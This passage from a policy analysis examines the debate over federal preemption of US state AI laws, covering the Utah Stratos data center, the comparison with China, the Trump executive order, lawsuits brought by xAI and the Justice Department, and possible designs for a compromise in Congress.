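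This is good evidence against the claim that state laws have already crippled investment. It doesn't show that they had no effect, because nobody knows how much companies would have invested without them. Investors may also have expected Congress or the courts to remove the strictest laws, and several of those laws had not yet taken effect. The totals also mostly reflect spending by a few very large companies, so they would not show whether state laws lead small businesses to give up AI tools such as hiring programs, which is the Chamber's concern.

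Comparing states would not solve the problem either. If a strict law in New York discourages a company in Texas from releasing a product nationwide, investment falls in both states and a comparison would show no difference. A better test would compare companies just above and just below a law's revenue threshold, before and after the law takes effect. California's law has been in force for less than a year, so there is little to compare yet.

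### Whether preemption would have reached zoning

Data centers are subject to a different set of rules, and whether the 2025 moratorium would have affected those rules is disputed. Representatives of state legislatures and the Center for American Progress read the House text as broad enough to threaten state and local rules on data centers. The wording gives this reading some support. The bill's definition of an AI system included hardware that operates even partly using AI, and data centers contain a lot of such hardware. The bill also exempted laws that streamline zoning and permitting for AI, which would have been unnecessary if the ban did not cover zoning at all.

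The opposing reading is that a zoning code regulates land and buildings, not AI systems. A limit on noise or water use applies to a data center as it would to a factory, so the exception for laws that treat AI and comparable non-AI systems alike would have protected it. This seems the better reading for ordinary zoning. A county that imposed a moratorium only on AI data centers would have had a weaker case, and a court might have had to decide.

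The White House later tried to remove the doubt. In December 2025, David Sacks wrote on X that preemption would not apply to local infrastructure or force communities to host data centers they did not want. His statement is consistent with the data-center exemption in that month's executive order.

Congress could override local zoning. Christian Britschgi, writing in Reason in September 2026, points to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limited how local governments could use zoning against cell towers. But such an override has become much harder politically. Britschgi describes large majorities opposed to data centers in their own communities, local governments proposing moratoriums almost daily, and a growing number of governors restricting projects, including some who used to welcome them. Trump has so far used persuasion, warning in August that communities that reject data centers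 will "end up being backwards and poor".

### O'Leary's project in Utah

The Utah project, Stratos, won quick local approval. In early May 2026, the Box Elder County commissioners unanimously passed two resolutions supporting it, the Standard-Examiner reported. Hundreds of people came to protest, but the commission took no public comment at the meeting, according to News From The States. At the time, the plan covered 40,000 acres and included a power plant that could produce up to 9 gigawatts.

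County approval left most of the permitting still to do. Knox and Cabrera (2026), in *Renderings show vision for massive data center proposed in Utah*, describe the remaining steps. A local committee and the board of the Military Installation Development Authority, a state body that is O'Leary's partner in the project, have to review a master plan. The developer then needs to meet subdivision and site-plan rules before it can get a building permit. For an air permit, it must monitor the air for a full year before applying, then show that it won't violate federal emissions standards. Tim Davis, the state's environmental commissioner, stressed that he was guessing but thought his agency's approvals could take two years, well short of the seven years O'Leary talks about.

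Political pressure forced the first big change to O'Leary's Utah data center project. Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate, demanded a 75 percent cut in its footprint (Wehner, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary says Utah AI data center project will shrink*). On June 4, O'Leary agreed to give up about 20,000 acres (Harris, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary says he’ll shrink the Box Elder data center*). FOX 13 put the reduction at 19,430 acres, or just under half.

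The data center may not be smaller in the long run, even on fewer acres. O'Leary promised in August to cut it from nine gigawatts to one, but the company's later account is less clear about whether that cut is permanent. KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*, published on October 1, reports a limit of 1.5 gigawatts on the first phase of power generation, while people involved in the project have said the total could eventually reach nine gigawatts. Paul Palandjian, the chief executive of O'Leary Digital, told KSL that the project was "not on hold" and was in pre-development.

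Water is now the main open question. The developers withdrew their first large water application in May after thousands of objections. State law had just changed in ways that could help them when they reapplied, according to Axios' *New Utah law limits opposition to massive data center proposal* (2026). The new application had drawn more than 900 formal protests by the December 1 deadline, including one from the state's wildlife agency, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026).

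The two sides give similar estimates of how much water the project would use. Earthjustice, a law firm representing environmental groups, estimates about 987 acre-feet a year, or more than 300 million gallons. Palandjian's figure is under 900,000 gallons a day, which is at most about 330 million gallons a year. O'Leary Digital argues that the project will consume no new water because the company is taking over an existing ranch's water right. Earthjustice objects that the project would turn a seasonal farm right into a year-round industrial supply.

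A decision can take up to 18 months, and either side can then go to court. Three lawsuits were already pending in October, including one over the county's decision to block a public vote on the project. The developer needs other permits before it can start building, and Utah legislators are planning more rules for data centers.

State AI laws do not appear in these accounts of the permits, lawsuits and protests. If Congress had passed the moratorium in July 2025, O'Leary would almost certainly still need the same water right and air permit. Faster permitting would help him more, but it would not have stopped Adams, who was responding to public anger.

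### The comparison with China

O'Leary's comparison with China depends on what one counts. Public directories list several thousand data centers in the United States and only several hundred in China, but they count a small server building the same as a gigawatt campus and probably omit many Chinese sites. His remark that China builds a data center every month also doesn't account for how much computing each one can do.

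O'Leary is right that American permits can take years, but a seven-year wait is not the rule everywhere in the country. Elon Musk's xAI said it built its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. Not every developer could do the same, because xAI used an existing factory building and relied partly on gas turbines whose permits were disputed locally.

O'Leary's argument is strongest on electricity. China generates more than twice as much as the United States and has been adding capacity much faster. An American company that has bought chips but can't get power for them loses time that a Chinese competitor might not.

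China lags behind in chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same work. Comparing two sites can't establish the gap between the two countries, and the gap could narrow as Huawei increases production. Still, fast construction and plentiful power have not been enough to give China the data centers with the most computing capacity.

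This makes O'Leary's position on exports hard to reconcile with his warnings about China. He wants the United States to sell AI chips even to its rivals, which would give China what it lacks most. American permitting delays would then matter more, because China could fill its new data centers with better chips.

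## The case for letting states regulate AI, and the replies

The critics known to have answered O'Leary by name were arguing about his Utah data center, not about state AI laws. CP24 (2026) reported that after he said on Fox News that China was paying two groups to oppose the project, Gabi Finlayson of Elevate Strategies replied that they would be "the worst operatives in the entire world". Alliance for a Better Utah made a mocking fundraising video with a hammer and sickle. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reported that the group's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. On June 25 O'Leary wrote on Instagram that he had "no evidence" of Chinese funding for either group, according to Fortune. Critics of preemption have otherwise directed their arguments at Trump, Cruz and the AI companies, who share O'Leary's fear that regulation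 will give China the lead.

### A ban with no federal rules behind it

The 40 state attorneys general who opposed the moratorium in May 2025 told Congress it would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms". Their most concrete worry, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI* (Gorecki, Chun and Singer, 2025), was that it might block the parts of some state privacy laws that let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions or that require companies to assess the risks of profiling people.

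Some Republicans made the same objection. Blackburn said Congress "can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens", and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed AI measures of his own. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, wrote on the day of Trump's executive order that states had to help protect children and families.

Supporters of the moratorium reply that general law would still apply. A company that deceives customers or discriminates in hiring breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. This reply is strong for old harms that people now commit with new tools, but weaker where AI makes a new product possible. In 2026, for example, Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which uses AI to add realistic nudity to a picture of someone. An older harassment law might apply to the person who spreads such an image, but it is much less clear that it would apply to the company whose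 program made it.

Supporters can also say that later bills would replace state rules with federal ones. The FRONTIER Act is the best example, and in some respects it is stricter than any of the three state laws on advanced models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while California's law allows $1 million per violation. The largest developers would have to give a federally licensed outside organization access to their unredacted records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then, after a written finding, for 90 days at a time. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the main duties, much like the shared enforcement they had asked Congress for.

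The objection about a gap is therefore weak against that bill, which would displace state rules only on the matters it regulates itself, but much stronger against the 2025 moratorium and the executive order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* concedes that 50 sets of rules cause real compliance problems, but criticizes the administration for offering no workable alternative. Blackburn's own 2026 draft fits this reading. As Biometric Update describes it, the draft combines preemption with a duty of care for AI developers and safeguards for minors, and would phase out Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

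### State experiments and their effects elsewhere

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, defended state regulation on the day Trump signed his order. They argue in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) that the states' advantage is "speed and locality". States can try different rules, compare the results and give Congress something to build on.

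Events since then support them. California passed its law on advanced models first, then New York and Illinois adapted it, with Illinois adding audits. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the draft Great American AI Act then took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from the California law. Colorado also replaced its 2024 law, but that is a less clear example of learning because the Justice Department was pressuring the state.

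Sanders and Schneier are less convincing when they compare AI with other industries. They say that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local regulation, but federal law sets many of the most important rules for those products. A state generally can't set its own crash standard for new cars where a federal standard covers the same matter, and the Food and Drug Administration decides which new drugs companies may sell. Fortune (2025) gives better examples, such as food safety and environmental standards, where federal law sets a minimum in some areas and states add to it. But those examples support a federal minimum, not leaving the whole subject to the states.

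Thierer, Frazier and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) object that the experiments don't stay in the states that run them, since California or New York can in effect set national policy. Sanders and Schneier report that Vice President JD Vance makes a more partisan version of this objection, wanting preemption to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. The objection makes a fair point about democracy, since a Texan who uses a model designed around California's rules has no vote in California. But it applies mainly to rules on how developers build models, and a16z itself would let states police harmful uses of AI within their borders.

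David Sacks has tried to turn this complaint into a constitutional argument. The law firm Goodwin (2025) quotes his example of a company that develops a model in one state, trains it in another, runs it in a third and delivers it over national networks. Sacks calls this "clearly interstate commerce", which the Constitution's Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate.

He is probably right about that, but it doesn't follow that states must stay out. When Congress has not acted, courts apply a weaker limit, the dormant Commerce Clause, which mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says in Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025) that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time". He cites a 2023 Supreme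 Court decision that upheld California's rules on pork even though they affected farmers in other states.

California lost an earlier pork case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which Bullock discusses. The Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on certain pork sales because a federal statute already barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. Congress has passed no such law for AI, so Sacks's example is a good argument for Congress's power to preempt state AI laws but a poor one for striking them down now.

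Bullock opposes broad preemption but argues that states are poorly equipped to run complicated technical programs, which is a better argument for preemption than the one Sacks gives. The Illinois law has developers pay their own auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their clients the least trouble. California has a similar problem with safety frameworks, because xAI can comply by publishing a document that describes its practices only in general terms. A federal agency could license the auditors and set a minimum standard for the documents. This is a strong case for a federal program, although Congress could create one without displacing the state laws.

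### Who benefits from preemption

Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, responded to the executive order by accusing Trump and Sacks of "running a con". His office's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* says the order would enrich the president and his associates, but offers little evidence. Sanders and Schneier make a related argument that doesn't depend on corruption. They argue that AI companies are spending more and more on lobbying, and that preemption would let those companies concentrate on Washington while voters' state representatives lose their say.

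Critics also have some reason to doubt that competition with China explains the policy. When Trump signed the order, he said the United States had to be unified because China was. But he had recently let Nvidia sell its second-most advanced AI chips to China. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told NPR that, depending on the quantity, the sales could dilute the main American advantage. Chip exports seem likely to affect the race more directly than a state's audit rules do, though a president could sincerely support the sales and still believe that competing with China requires a unified policy.

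Industry groups reply, as Thierer does, that small firms need preemption most. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) said that fragmented state laws could deprive small businesses and startups of the tools they need to compete. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* notes that the executive order makes the same point about startups. Sanders and Schneier's observation that AI companies already comply with stricter European rules doesn't answer this argument, because it is evidence about Google and Microsoft, not new companies.

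But the narrower federal bills would do little for most startups. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on catastrophic risk, which apply to companies that train the most advanced models, and few startups train them. It would leave states free to regulate businesses that use AI in hiring or lending, where a small firm is more likely to need a lawyer. To help those firms, Congress would have to preempt a much wider range of laws, including many that protect consumers, and preemption faces the strongest opposition there.

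Newsom's office cites startups as evidence in favor of state regulation. California is home to 33 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies, it says, and the Bay Area received 51 percent of the funding for American AI startups on the platform Carta in the year to mid-2025. These figures suggest that California's willingness to regulate had not driven founders away. But the funding period ended before California passed its law on advanced models, and a startup that moved away would still face California's rules on what it sells in the state.

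The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, claims that preempting state AI laws would benefit the whole country. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion from higher tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate therefore mostly puts a dollar figure on the belief that state laws slow adoption.

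### What a president can do without Congress

Before the order came out, DeSantis wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress theoretically could. Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, agreed that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order seems to rest on the same assumption, since it calls for legislation from Congress. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that companies still have to comply with state laws until a court strikes them down or Congress preempts them.

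Attorney General Pam Bondi created the order's AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. Her memo lists interference with interstate commerce among the grounds for suing states, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. But when the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April, one of its main arguments was about discrimination. Colorado's law exempted AI systems that companies use to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and the department argued that this authorized unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. That argument is unrelated to the patchwork of state laws, since it would apply just as well to a federal law with the same exemption.

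No court ruled on xAI's challenge to the Colorado AI Act. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while a request for an injunction was pending, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, and then the legislature replaced the law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement in July still focused on the version Colorado had repealed.

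A court has ruled on Minnesota's nudification ban, which took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI had sued five days earlier, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment, and the Justice Department filed in its support, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and faced no irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day. The judge did not discuss whether the law is constitutional, and the suit was about free speech, so the ruling does not test Sacks's theory of interstate commerce.

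The funding conditions have a different legal weakness. Congress controls federal spending, so a president can add conditions to a grant only where Congress has allowed it. Congress created the BEAD program to extend broadband, not to influence AI policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have tied new BEAD money to a pause on state AI laws. A state that lost funds could argue that the administration was imposing a condition Congress had considered and dropped. The administration could answer that the order applies only as far as federal law allows, and that Congress gave the Commerce Department some discretion over the program.

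Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that works on AI risks and child safety, argues that the order can succeed even if courts reject all of it, because states will fear becoming targets. Colorado's retreat is consistent with this, but the growing number of state AI laws in 2026 suggests the effect has been limited. By the end of November, neither the task force nor the trade commission had obtained a ruling that federal law preempts a state AI law.

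### A floor, a ceiling or a narrow preemption

Lawsuits have produced so little that supporters of preemption need Congress. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, concludes that preemption will take bipartisan compromise. There is more room for compromise than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Frazier and Thierer count Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, among the moratorium's supporters in 2025. The 40 attorneys general said they would welcome a federal framework for high-risk AI if they could help enforce it. Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only if it sets up strong federal programs on the same subjects.

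Bullock rejects the draft Great American AI Act because he thinks its preemption would go well beyond that. He expects courts applying the draft's phrase "specifically regulating" to consider a law's effects as well as its wording. A law aimed at companies that offer chatbots could then be preempted if the only realistic way to comply is to train the model differently. He thinks the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's new law and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly several states' laws on chatbots for children.

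| Design | What an investor in AI would get | What a state would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | A national minimum, with stricter rules in some states | The power to go further than Congress |
| Federal ceiling | One set of rules on the matters covered, until Congress changes it | General laws, and a role in enforcement if Congress grants one |
| Narrow preemption with an end date | One set of rules on a few named matters, for a few years | Its other AI laws, and its full powers once the ban expires |

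A federal floor offers investors the least relief. It could reduce duplication if states accepted the federal reports and audits as meeting their own requirements, but companies would have to keep watching every state legislature. A ceiling is much better for an investor who wants uniform rules, though a later Congress could make them stricter. The main risk of a ceiling for states is that Congress sets weak rules and doesn't update them.

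Narrow preemption with an end date looks like the most promising compromise, but neither of the two main House proposals of 2026 quite offers it. The Great American AI Act's ban on state laws would expire after three years, but it may be broad. The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrow, according to a July summary of the bill, but has no end date. Three years is also short for an investor who expects to take much longer to earn back the cost of a data center.

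The main disagreement is over whether Congress would keep a national standard up to date. Bullock thinks it is also dangerous for Congress to do nothing. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. He argues that such improvised decisions will continue until Congress writes proper rules. But states have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he fears that broad preemption would lock in rules written for the models of 2026. An end date on preemption would force Congress to renew it or let the states act again. Until that date, states could not pass the laws on AI development they might otherwise adopt from 2027 to 2029, when Bullock expects the risks to be greater and easier to see.
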